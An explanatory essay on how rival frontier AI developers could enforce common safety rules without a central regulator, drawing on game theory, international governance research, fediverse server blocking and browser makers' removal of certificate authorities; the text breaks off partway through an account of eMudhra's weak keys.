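# How AI developers could coordinate without a central authority

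## What does it mean for AI developers to coordinate without a central authority?

A small number of private companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each of these frontier developers sets its own policy on how to test a model, how to protect it and when to release it. Developers coordinate when they follow common rules on some of these matters. They do so without a central authority when no body has the power to write the rules for all of them and enforce compliance.

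Governments still have considerable legal power over AI companies. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites American export controls, which have restricted access to the advanced chips that frontier models need. But it also notes that private firms make many of the most important decisions, including what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. International agreements have only a weak influence on those firms. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, for example, UN member states committed to aligning their digital legislation with human rights law, but only called on technology companies to respect human rights.

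### Why rivals might want common rules

A developer with a better model takes business from its rivals, so every developer has a reason to move fast. A serious accident could hurt all of them, including the careful ones. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this situation with two firms. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. The size of the risk depends only on the more capable firm, so a firm that stops work entirely loses ground and is still exposed to the risk its rival creates. The model counts only the firms' own losses; if they also cared about harm to everyone else, restraint would be easier.

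*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that without a common rule, one company tends to cut its safety testing to release sooner, the others follow, and all of them end up investing less in safety than they would prefer while their relative positions stay much the same. Developers have recognised this problem. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it feared a late "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower work on capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in the lead, a suspicion that applies to any rule competitors favour.

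### Two problems, two payoff tables

Some common rules are almost self-enforcing. Suppose developers A and B must each choose a format for the messages their AI systems exchange, and the systems work together only if the formats match. In each cell below, the first number is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B chooses format X | B chooses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses format X** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
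| **A chooses format Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

When two AI developers both benefit from using the same format, each will choose the one it expects the other to choose. In *Coordination and collaboration*, an article on cooperation between states, Stein (1982) calls such agreements self-enforcing, because a party that departs from one immediately harms itself, without anyone having to retaliate. A driver who runs a red light, for example, risks a collision. The developers may well disagree over which format to adopt, particularly if each has built its products around a different one, but once they have settled on a format, neither gains by abandoning it.

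Now suppose the common rule demands a costly safety step, say an extra month of testing before release.

| | B complies | B skips the step |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A skips the step** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 5 by skipping, since A then reaches the market first. If B skips, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by skipping. A does better by skipping in either case. The same holds for B, so both skip and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. A developer that skips while the other complies is a free rider, because it benefits from the other's restraint without restraining itself. Stein uses the word "collaboration" only for agreements that overcome a dilemma like this one, and holds that they need ways to monitor cheating and secure compliance. A promise alone doesn't change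 the payoffs, at least if the two developers face the choice only once.

A single agreement can contain both problems. Developers would have little trouble keeping to a standard form for reporting accidents, but they would find it harder to report their own embarrassing accidents honestly.

How well the second table fits AI is open to dispute. Only the order of the numbers matters, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cautions about a similar table. The paper also challenges that order. It argues that racing raises the risks, promises less than its advocates suppose, and makes opponents more likely to race too, so it may not benefit even the racer. If skipping alone were worth 2 instead of 5, A would comply if it were confident that B would, and the two would need little more than reassurance about each other's intentions.

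Whether developers face a dilemma also depends partly on how dangerous their work is. If the risk is low enough, safety is not worth what they give up for it, and the dilemma disappears. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 each in a round, while two safe players get 1 each. But unsafe play builds up risk over the whole race. Two safe players can expect 59 each by the end, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping a loss that wipes out everything. Once the probability of that loss passes about 13 per cent, both would be better off playing safe, although unsafe play remains tempting in every round.

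### Central, federated and polycentric arrangements

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for Australia's AI Safety Institute, sets out three tiers of governance. It covers AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, and what happens when agents from different organisations interact. The tiers differ in how much governance any two agents are sure to have in common, and they also apply reasonably well to the companies that build the models.

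Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can correct any of them. The nearest equivalent for developers is a central arrangement, in which one body has authority over all developers. The parallel is loose because a regulator would not own the companies it regulated.

Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared framework, but each still governs its own agents. They negotiate the framework among themselves, or a mediating party sets it. The drawback is that no member can inspect or repair another's operations, so each must rely on the agreement or on a mediator.

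The last tier, which Reid and colleagues call open environments, has no central governing body and no framework that binds everyone. Strangers distrust each other at first. Any order comes from polycentric governance, in which several independent centres make rules and none has authority over all the others. Participants adopt shared standards voluntarily. Nobody can order a shutdown or set rules for the whole population, so coverage is inherently incomplete. A developer that doesn't participate is bound only by the laws of the countries where it operates.

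These arrangements can nest. A federation of frontier developers would be one centre of rule-making alongside governments, standards bodies and perhaps a second federation in another country.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests that a polycentric order may suit AI better than hierarchy or a single point of control. It draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of water and fisheries, where governments, private users and civil society governed a shared resource together. The precedent is encouraging, but it does not show that rules work without enforcement. Farmers who run their own irrigation canals appoint monitors and penalise neighbours who break the rules. Monitoring is also easier for them because they can see the water, whereas a frontier developer may keep its most capable model inside the company for months before a rival learns what it can do.

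### The case for and against a central body

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) is the fullest early treatment of that question. It defines centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution houses the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues. Trade governance, for example, is more centralised than environmental governance, because the World Trade Organization (WTO) covers most world trade, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

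The first argument for a central body is that it can be powerful. The WTO is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Separate institutions can work against each other for years. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged replacing ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to amend the treaty. A single body also costs less to take part in, which matters most to poorer states and to civil society groups that cannot send people to every meeting.

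Against this, Cihon and colleagues set slowness and brittleness. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to agree a 26 per cent cut in tariffs; the round of talks that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months to reach 38 per cent. A central institution may also fail to adapt once it exists, and it gives lobbyists a single target. If it fails, everything in its care fails with it, whereas a scattered system collapses only if all its parts break at once. (Scattering is no sure protection from lobbyists, since powerful actors can afford to send representatives to every forum.)

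Coordination also involves a trade-off between breadth and depth, because strict rules deter participants and bringing in more participants tends to weaken the rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change removed most of its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Cihon and colleagues doubt that a central AI body could have both wide membership and strong enforcement powers.

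The paper leaves other considerations undecided. One is forum shopping, in which a party chooses whichever institution suits it. This sometimes breaks a deadlock and sometimes lets a party avoid scrutiny by choosing a forum with little power. Another is whether separate bodies would learn to work together, since they may instead come into conflict. The paper concludes that a well-designed central institution could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For now, it recommends monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill the gaps.

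Later writers have mostly favoured working with the existing, fragmented institutions. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) regard stronger coordination among them as the most desirable and realistic path, given the rivalry between states. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls efforts at consolidation premature. Governance has also become more fragmented in practice. Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, describes a rapid spread of new, partly overlapping arrangements, and there are now more than a hundred institutions in the field. In July 2025 China proposed another, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, it would admit any sovereign state, while several Western-led bodies select members by shared values. They see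 it as the beginning of a second pole in AI governance, which makes a single global authority look less likely.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns states, and some of it applies less well to companies. The trade-off between breadth and depth applies fully, because strict rules would put off some developers, and any that stayed outside could free-ride on the rest. Slowness is less of a problem, since a company can adopt a safety rule without years of treaty ratification, though it can drop the rule just as fast. Companies also choose the forums that suit them. Cihon and colleagues noticed that leading AI firms sat on an expert group of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, but seemed to give United Nations meetings less priority.

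### The five parts of a design

Any arrangement for common rules, central or not, has to settle five things: the rules, membership, monitoring, penalties, and the terms of exit and severance. Which parts developers need depends on the problem they face. A shared technical format requires only a rule and a list of who has adopted it, while the costly safety step requires all five.

It is easy to set up an institution that has a formal structure but no way to enforce its rules. Guey and colleagues score AI governance bodies from 0 to 5 on whether they have a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. A body could score 5 without having any way to detect violations.

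The rules must define compliance in terms an outsider could check. A named test with a pass mark leaves less room for argument than an instruction to "test the model thoroughly." Membership determines whose conduct the rules cover. A federation might admit only frontier developers, which keeps the group small, or also admit cloud providers and others whose cooperation developers need.

The penalty needed to deter breaches depends on how often they are discovered. Suppose that, in the safety table, a developer is penalized whenever the others discover that it skipped the step. Skipping the step while the other developer complies is worth 2 more than complying, so if every breach is discovered, any penalty above 2 makes compliance the better choice whatever the other developer does. If only half are discovered, the penalty must exceed 4. Deterrence also depends on the detection lag, which is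 the time between a breach and its discovery by the other parties. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay before rivals can see a firm's new capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain, because the firm can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

Without a central authority, members must impose penalties themselves, and a member that dislikes a penalty may leave. The terms of exit and severance therefore matter more in a federation than under a regulator. Exit is a member's decision to leave, and severance is a decision by one or more members to cut their links with another.

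Five families might take turns driving one another's children to school. If one father changes his working hours and drops out of the rota, that is exit. If a mother starts reading her phone at the wheel, and the other families stop putting their children in her car and stop collecting hers, that is severance. A single family could also do this alone, by keeping its own child out of her car while the rest carried on. The mother keeps her car and licence and can go on driving as before, but she loses the lifts, and the remaining families each have to drive more often. Similarly, an AI developer that the others cut off would keep its chips, staff and models, and would lose only what the other members had been supplying, such as early warnings about security flaws.

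## How do independent servers share a social network, and what happens when one cuts off another?

The fediverse is a network of independently run social media servers whose users can follow and reply to one another. Much as with email, a person with an account on one server can reach people on the others. Kissane and Kazemi's *Findings Report* (2024) cites counts of more than 29,000 servers and 10 million accounts in summer 2024, up from about 6,000 servers and 2 million accounts in early 2022. Most accounts are on servers that run Mastodon, free software for short, Twitter-style posts.

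No company or agency governs the whole network. Each server's administrator sets its rules and cannot give orders to other administrators. The servers share ActivityPub, a public technical standard for exchanging posts, replies and follows. Compliance with the standard is close to self-enforcing, since a server that departs from the format can no longer communicate with the rest. Good conduct is harder to secure, because an administrator who ignores spammers saves a lot of work, while users of other servers suffer most of the nuisance.

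### The path of a post

Suppose Ana has an account on a server for gardeners, and Ben has one on a server for his town. When Ben asks to follow Ana, his server sends the request to hers, which accepts it at once or waits for Ana's approval, depending on her settings. When Ana posts a photograph, her server stores the post and sends a copy to every server where she has a follower. Ben's server checks that the message came from Ana's server, stores its own copy and shows it to Ben. If he replies, his server sends the reply back in the same way.

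Ana's administrator chose to give her an account, and can delete her post or close the account. Ben's administrator decides whether to accept anything from Ana's server and who can see it, but can delete only the local copy of her post. If Ana starts harassing Ben, his administrator can complain to hers, block only Ana, or block her whole server.

Mastodon servers accept messages from every server they have not blocked, so nobody screens new members of the network, and administrators have to cut off unacceptable ones afterwards. Administrators could instead approve each connection beforehand. One adviser whom Kissane and Kazemi interviewed thought that would be madness with even 20,000 servers, although he also thought that accepting everyone by default was close to breaking down. A federation of a few AI developers could check each applicant before admitting it.

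### Grades of severance

The documentation that Mastodon publishes for administrators describes three measures against a whole server.

| Measure | What the blocking server does | What happens to follows |
|---|---|---|
| Reject media | Ignores pictures and other files from the blocked server | Nothing changes |
| Limit | Hides the blocked server's accounts from everyone who doesn't already follow them | Existing follows continue; new ones from the blocked server need approval |
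| Suspend | Stores nothing from the blocked server except usernames | All follows between the two servers disappear |

Fediverse users call suspension "defederation", and sometimes use the word for limiting too. Suspension is hard to undo. If an administrator reverses it a week later, the servers can exchange posts again, but people have to find each other and restore the lost follows by hand.

Suspension does more to stop messages coming in than to stop information going out. Unless the administrator changes a setting, people on the suspended server can still read public posts on the server that suspended it.

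A suspended server also keeps running. Kissane and Kazemi point out that servers hosting extremist or illegal material stay online until the police or a hosting company acts, even when most of the fediverse has cut them off. This is tolerable when the harm travels through the link between servers, as harassment does. Cutting a server off helps much less against harm that can reach people by other routes, which is a serious problem for AI.

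### Shared blocklists

New administrators cannot investigate thousands of servers, so many start from someone else's blocklist, a file that names servers to block and sometimes gives reasons. Mastodon lets an administrator import a blocklist, review it and remove entries before applying it.

*Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 published lists of the servers they blocked, and 169 gave reasons. Spam was the most common reason, cited by 118 servers, followed by harassment and automated accounts. Large servers were more likely to publish their lists than small ones. Among servers with at least 1,000 users, 45 per cent did so, compared with 14 per cent of those with fewer than 25.

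Zhang and colleagues also compared five lists that many servers share. One, Seirdy Tier-0, generally includes a server only if it appears on at least 15 of 27 other blocklists, though its maintainer can override the result. Another requires agreement among 51 per cent of its sources, followed by a manual review. A third lists only the most notorious servers. Seirdy Tier-0's threshold protects against one administrator's grudge, but only to the extent that the 27 administrators judge independently. If ten of them copied from the same place, 15 listings may reflect only six independent judgments. Outsiders cannot check for such copying because the maintainer keeps the names of the source servers private.

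Administrators are wary of shared blocklists. Kissane and Kazemi interviewed 16 operators from 11 server teams, along with two advisers to a non-profit that supports moderators. All 11 teams blocked problem servers, but none of the operators was unreservedly positive about shared blocklists. Several wanted to receive recommendations from servers they trusted and decide on each recommendation themselves. Kissane and Kazemi chose conscientious teams with more than one person running the server, so a lone administrator with less time may well rely on the lists more.

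### What a block does to each side

Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, measured what happened to users after defederation. During 2021 and 2022 they checked servers' public blocklists every day to date each new block, and collected about 104 million public posts. They then selected active users who had replied to someone on the other server before the link was cut, since these users had a connection to lose. That left 214 blocks, affecting 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on the servers that blocked them.

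They paired each affected account with a similar one that had not been through a block, matching on traits such as how much it posted and how many other servers it interacted with. They compared the 13 weeks before each block with the 13 weeks after. To remove any general decline in posting, they subtracted the change in the comparison accounts from the change in the affected ones, a method known as difference-in-differences.

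A typical account on a blocked server posted 24.9 times a week just before the block and 19.6 times just after, a fall of about 21 per cent. The matched account used for comparison posted 22.8 times a week after the block. Colglazier and colleagues found no measurable change on the blocking servers, and conclude that administrators can block a troublesome server without reducing activity on their own.

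That conclusion is a little too strong for the data. With only 150 accounts on the blocking side, the effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 22 per cent to a rise of about 7 per cent, so the blocking side may have lost nothing, or nearly as much as the blocked side did.

To measure toxicity, Colglazier and colleagues used a program that estimates how likely a post is to be rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. Scores did not detectably change on either side of the block. The blocked users posted less but were no more polite. They also did not become angrier, as some users have after bans on other platforms. The researchers had expected little effect, because people on a blocked server often receive no explanation and may not realise they have been blocked. AI developers could avoid this problem by telling a member exactly which rule it had broken.

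The study has other limits. Administrators choose whom to block, so the blocked servers may have differed from the comparison servers in ways that the matching missed. Private messages were unavailable. The sample also leaves out accounts that went through blocks on more than one day, so the results do not cover a server that dozens of others block over a few weeks, which is when being cut off should do the most harm.

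### The Threads case

Before Meta arrived, fediverse servers had already cut off another network en masse. In 2019 Gab, a social network popular with the far right, switched to a fork of Mastodon, a copy of the software developed independently of the original. Administrators had spent several weeks organising, and most servers blocked Gab almost at once. They could not stop Gab from using the software, because anyone may copy Mastodon's code.

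In mid-2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched Threads, a rival to Twitter, and announced that it would connect Threads to the fediverse. Opponents circulated the *Anti Meta Fedi Pact*, a pledge to "block any instances [servers] owned by meta". According to *Should the Fediverse welcome its new surveillance-capitalism overlords?* (2023), an essay that favours blocking, hundreds of servers signed and hundreds more blocked Meta without signing. Their administrators cited Meta's record on privacy and hate speech, and feared for users who had come to the fediverse to escape harassment.

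Mastodon's founder, Eugen Rochko, welcomed Meta's adoption of ActivityPub as "a clear victory for our cause". The administrators of several large servers preferred to wait and block Threads only if it caused problems.

Nearly every team that Kissane and Kazemi interviewed brought up the decision about whether to block Threads, and their choices covered almost every option. On one server, the members split about evenly. The team noticed that the most vulnerable people were the ones asking for a block, and decided it would be wrong to make them suffer abuse and then report it. It blocked Threads in advance and accepted that some members would leave for servers that hadn't.

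Meta went ahead in December 2023, connecting a handful of employees' Threads accounts, and let ordinary users opt in from March 2024. By one informal tally, 41 per cent of servers had blocked Threads or promised to, but only about 24 per cent of users were on servers that had blocked it, limited it or promised a block. The largest server, mastodon.social, stayed connected. In the later survey by Zhang and colleagues, 40 of the 169 servers that gave reasons for their blocks named Facebook or Meta.

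Threads users made little use of the connection to other servers. *Should the Fediverse welcome its new surveillance-capitalism overlords?* quotes figures from January 2025, when mastodon.social had a record of about 25,000 Threads accounts that had switched on sharing. Only 800 Threads users followed anyone on mastodon.social. Meta had made following difficult, and by December 2025 it had put the project into maintenance mode.

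The pledge did what its signers most needed, which was to keep Threads away from their own users. It did not keep Meta out of the fediverse, and there is no sign that it caused Meta to lose interest. Meta had little to fear from a block. *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) reports that traffic to Threads in the spring of 2024 was more than a hundred times that of mastodon.social. With so small a network at the other end, Meta was getting almost nothing from the link. (A browser maker's refusal is far more frightening, because the companies it disciplines cannot do business without it.)

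Meta's Threads also blocked other servers, and *Last Week in Fediverse* reported that it published a list of them and an appeals form. Few fediverse servers offer as much, but the operators of some blocked servers still could not tell what they had done wrong.

### Bluesky's different division of labour

Bluesky, another rival to Twitter, uses a different standard called the AT Protocol. A Mastodon server holds its users' accounts, collects posts from elsewhere and moderates what they see. The AT Protocol splits these jobs among separate services. One server holds a person's account and posts. A relay gathers posts from all such servers into a single stream, and an app service turns the stream into the feeds that people read. Labelling services tag posts as, say, spam or harassment, and users can choose which labels to act on.

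The AT Protocol makes it easier to leave a host than Mastodon does. An account has a permanent identifier that doesn't depend on where it is stored, so a user can move to another host and keep both posts and followers. Someone who moves between Mastodon servers can bring followers along but has to leave behind old posts and their personal list of blocked accounts. Kissane and Kazemi found that these losses weaken the promise that unhappy users can simply go elsewhere.

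But the AT Protocol also concentrates power, because relays and app services have to handle posts from the entire network. Anyone may run one, and *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) describes communities that have built their own apps, feeds and labelling services. Most users still reach the network through services that the Bluesky company operates, though. If the company stops showing an account, it disappears for most people at once, even though its posts remain on the server that holds them. A Mastodon administrator can't hide an account on another server from most of the network in this way.

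The company is therefore a gatekeeper, meaning that others need its acceptance to reach users. Rules that make it easy to leave do not prevent this. For example, AI developers could all be free to quit a federation and still depend on one cloud provider that could shut any of them out.

### Overwork, hasty blocks and large hosts

Volunteers do most of the moderating on the fediverse. Many of the teams that Kissane and Kazemi studied had more than one moderator for every 1,000 members. In 2020 Meta had roughly one for every 250,000 active users of Facebook and Instagram. The fediverse's better ratio depends on volunteers' free time, and much of their work is duplicated because thousands of teams judge the same spammers separately. During one spam attack, moderators had to handle hundreds of reports one by one because Mastodon had no way to select several at once.

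Tired moderators can make hasty decisions about other servers. Moderators often warn each other about bad servers under a shared hashtag, #FediBlock, and the warnings may not include evidence. One administrator told Kissane and Kazemi about repeatedly spending a dozen hours tracing an accusation to its source, only to find something like "a relatively mild, friendly article". A less patient administrator would have blocked the server or ignored the warning. Most teams publish rules for their own members, but few have written down when they will cut off another server. Mastodon has no dedicated channel for one team to ask another for its side of the story.

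In *Governing Together*, Hwang, Rollins and colleagues (2025) asked 24 participants, mostly administrators, moderators, organisers and developers, how they would fix these problems. They held four workshops in June and July 2025 and interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards. Some wanted each server to display a standard label, like the nutrition facts on food, showing how it makes decisions. One participant, whose server decides democratically and therefore slowly, worried that other servers might block it while its members were still deliberating.

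Participants also wanted options between full connection and none. A new server might start out silenced and gain a fuller connection as it proved trustworthy. Groups of servers that trusted one another could share reports, agree on a few minimum rules and drop any member that broke them. Two teams might stay in contact even after one had blocked the other.

These are ideas from a workshop, and nobody has shown that they work at scale. Participants doubted that busy administrators would adopt another tool, and some feared that shared tools would make every server alike. Each session opened with the example of lobster fishermen in Maine, who defend their harbour's territory by cutting intruders' traps. Participants remarked that the fishermen live near each other and depend on the same catch, while fediverse servers have little in common. Frontier developers are closer to the fishermen in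 this respect, because they are few and exposed to the same disaster.

Another problem is the uneven size of servers. In June 2024 mastodon.social had about 230,000 monthly active users, while no other fully connected server had more than 25,000. Many of the rest hosted a single account. These figures do not show whether concentration is increasing, but newcomers have a reason to choose the biggest server, since Mastodon's website offers it to them directly and gives almost no information about how the others are run.

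A very large server is hard to block. Two of the moderators Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to block mastodon.social, which they thought poorly moderated, but doing so would have cut their own members off from a huge number of people. Several of Kissane and Kazemi's operators said that most of the spam and harassment their members reported came from very large, lightly moderated servers. The servers that cause the most trouble may therefore be among the hardest to block. In a federation of four or five frontier developers, every member might be that hard to cut off.

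## How do browser makers discipline certificate issuers without a regulator?

When a browser shows a padlock beside a web address, it has checked the site's certificate, a small signed file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. Certificate authorities issue these files and vouch that whoever runs a site controls its address. Most are companies, but government agencies run a few. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, each keep their own list of authorities they accept, and no regulator makes that decision for the world's browsers. An authority removed from even one list can lose its business. *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, 2024) treats the resulting security as a public good that private actors supply.

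### From the bank's server to the padlock

Suppose a bank wants a certificate for its website. It generates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. An authority checks that the bank controls the web address, for instance by asking it to post a particular code there. The authority then signs a certificate containing the address, the public key and an expiry date.

When a customer opens the site, the bank's server sends her browser the certificate and proves that it holds the matching secret key. The browser checks the address, the dates and the authority's signature. *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (2020) describes the usual chain of signatures, in which a root certificate on the browser's list signs an intermediate certificate, and the intermediate signs the bank's. If the chain leads to a root on the list, the browser and the server set up an encrypted connection.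 If it doesn't, the browser shows a full-screen warning that the connection is not private.

No bank will pay for a certificate that triggers a browser warning for its customers. It can't ask them to switch browsers, so it needs a certificate that every major browser accepts. A refusal by one browser maker is therefore almost as damaging to a certificate authority as a refusal by all four major ones. By contrast, a Mastodon server that loses its link to one other server can still reach thousands more.

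Each listed authority also endangers every website, because it can normally issue a certificate for any address, including those of its rivals' customers. A criminal who had a false certificate for the bank and could intercept traffic could pose as the bank, and the browser would still show the padlock. Durumeric (2024), in *Re-architecting Today's Internet trust and transparency*, counts 1,364 authorities. When researchers first scanned the internet for authorities, they found that Coca-Cola, Disney, authoritarian governments and small towns could all issue certificates for any site. One careless authority can harm the customers of all the others, much as one developer's accident could harm every AI company.

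### Votes in the forum

Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association. Its baseline requirements cover certificates for servers publicly reachable over the internet. They specify how an authority must check an applicant, how long a certificate may last, and when the authority must revoke (cancel) it. In some cases, the authority must do so within 24 hours. A proposal passes if it wins two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and a majority of those cast by browser makers and other software suppliers.

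The forum cannot punish anyone. Its requirements are binding because browser makers include them among the conditions for staying on their lists, and each maker can add its own conditions. Mozilla's root store policy takes precedence over any requirement that conflicts with it. Google has decided that Chrome will accept no more than two roots for websites from any authority starting in September 2027. DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, has been moving its customers to the two roots it will keep.

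The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) proposed to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to a little over a year. A shorter life limits the harm a faulty certificate can do, but customers have to replace their certificates more often. All seven software suppliers that voted were in favour, but the ballot failed because issuers voted against it by 20 to 11.

Apple imposed the limit anyway. In February 2020 it announced that its devices would reject any certificate issued from 1 September that lasted more than 398 days. Entrust's *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime* (2020) warned that Apple might also remove the root of any authority that broke the limit from its systems. Google followed Apple. Cooper, of the consultancy PKI Solutions, put the two companies' combined share of browser use at over 80 per cent, and no authority could sell certificates that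 failed for that many visitors. In July 2020 the CA/Browser Forum passed *Ballot SC031* (2020), titled "Browser Alignment", which brought the common rules into line with what browser makers already demanded. Seven issuers that had voted against the 2019 proposal voted for this one.

By 2025 open opposition had disappeared. Apple proposed reducing the limit in steps, from 398 days to 47, between March 2026 and March 2029. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 issuers voted in favour, 5 abstained and none voted against, and all four browser makers supported it. The issuers may have changed their minds, because software that renews certificates automatically had made short lifetimes less of a burden and the timetable gave everyone four years to adapt. But they knew from 2020 that a no vote would not stop Apple, so the tally is weak evidence of what they wanted.

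Browser makers like short certificate lifetimes partly because revocation works badly. When an authority revokes a certificate, the notice may reach a browser late or not at all, but any browser can read the certificate's expiry date. After that date, the site needs a new certificate from an authority.

### How a public log proves what it contains

For years, outsiders could not see which certificates authorities were issuing. Durumeric notes that wrongly issued certificates were found by chance, through Google's web crawler, a scan of the internet or a user. Certificate Transparency introduced public logs that anyone can search, so a bank can look for certificates in its name that it never requested. Chrome has required authorities to log new certificates since April 2018 and Safari since October 2018, according to Encryption Consulting.

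An authority submits each certificate to at least two logs. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to add it, and browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without these promises. A log's operator might break the promise or later delete an entry. To make this detectable, logs use a structure called a Merkle tree, which relies on digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short string that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

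Take a log with eight certificates. The operator fingerprints each certificate, joins the fingerprints in pairs and fingerprints each pair. It repeats this until a single fingerprint covers the whole log, then signs and publishes that one. If a bank wants proof that the third certificate is present, the operator sends three values:

- the fingerprint of the fourth certificate
- the combined fingerprint of the first and second
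- the combined fingerprint of the fifth to the eighth

The bank fingerprints the third certificate itself and combines the result with each of these values in turn. If the result matches the published fingerprint, the certificate is in the log, because the operator could not have invented values that produce that match. Doubling the log adds only one value to the proof, so a log of a billion certificates needs about 30 values. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. If the operator showed different logs to different people, they would discover this if they compared the signed fingerprints they had received.

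All this is useful only if somebody checks. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders about 18 months after Fina issued the first. Its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) concedes that the company should have noticed earlier. Fina apparently made the certificates for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

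### Authorities that browser makers have cut off

Google has given authorities anything from a few days to several months before Chrome stopped accepting their new certificates.

| Authority | Announcement | When Chrome stops accepting new certificates | What happens to existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | August 2011 | Within days | They stop working too |
| Symantec | September 2017 | December 2017 | They stop working in two batches, in April and October 2018 |
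| Entrust | June 2024 | After 11 November 2024 | They work until they expire |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | May 2025 | After 31 July 2025 | They work until they expire |
| eMudhra (older root) | By early November 2026 | After 16 November 2026 | They work until they expire |

Attackers broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and made false certificates for Google, Microsoft and others. ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust* reports that a later investigation identified 531 of them. *WebPKI and Non-Governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Grindal, Srivastava and Mueller, 2023) reports that the attackers' main aim was to intercept the email of Gmail users in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that July but told none of the browser makers. Google had built the keys for its own sites into Chrome, so the browser warned an Iranian user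 about a false Google certificate, and he raised the alarm. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September, and the Dutch government, which had used its certificates for official websites, took over the company's operations while finding replacements. Certificate authorities had largely set their own standards until then, and the first baseline requirements took effect the following year.

Symantec was much harder to remove, because it was one of the largest certificate authorities and blocking it suddenly would have broken a large part of the web. In 2015, Google found that a Symantec brand had issued an unauthorised certificate for google.com. In January 2017, an independent researcher found more improper certificates by searching the public logs. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert that year, and its customers had until October 2018 at the latest to replace their old certificates.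 The case shows that browser makers can remove even a very large authority if they do it slowly.

Entrust lost Google's trust without a comparable disaster. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, documented in public incident reports, and concludes that continued trust was "no longer justified". 9to5Google's *Chrome will distrust CA certificates from Entrust later this year* (2024) names MoneyGram and the accounting firm EY among those whose websites were affected. These websites could keep their current certificates until expiry, but had to buy the next ones elsewhere. Google also warned Entrust that further breaches could bring the removal forward. At the start of 2025 a competitor, Sectigo, acquired Entrust's public certificate business, according to Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure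 raises questions about digital identity trust*.

Chrome gave Chunghwa Telecom, from Taiwan, and Netlock, from Hungary, only two months' notice that it would stop trusting their new certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites its policy that an authority's value to Chrome users must exceed the risk of keeping it. Chunghwa kept its seat in the CA/Browser Forum and voted on the forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026) more than a year later, but a vote on the rules is worth far less to an issuer than a place on Chrome's list.

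### Eight bad keys

In October 2026 a researcher known as Wayne found that eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had made eight intermediate certificates with very weak secret keys. A key of this type should be a random number more than 100 digits long, but these were all below 256, and one was 4. Anyone could work them out in under a second and forge a certificate for any website. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* traces the fault to one line of a script the company had written to move keys between two machines.

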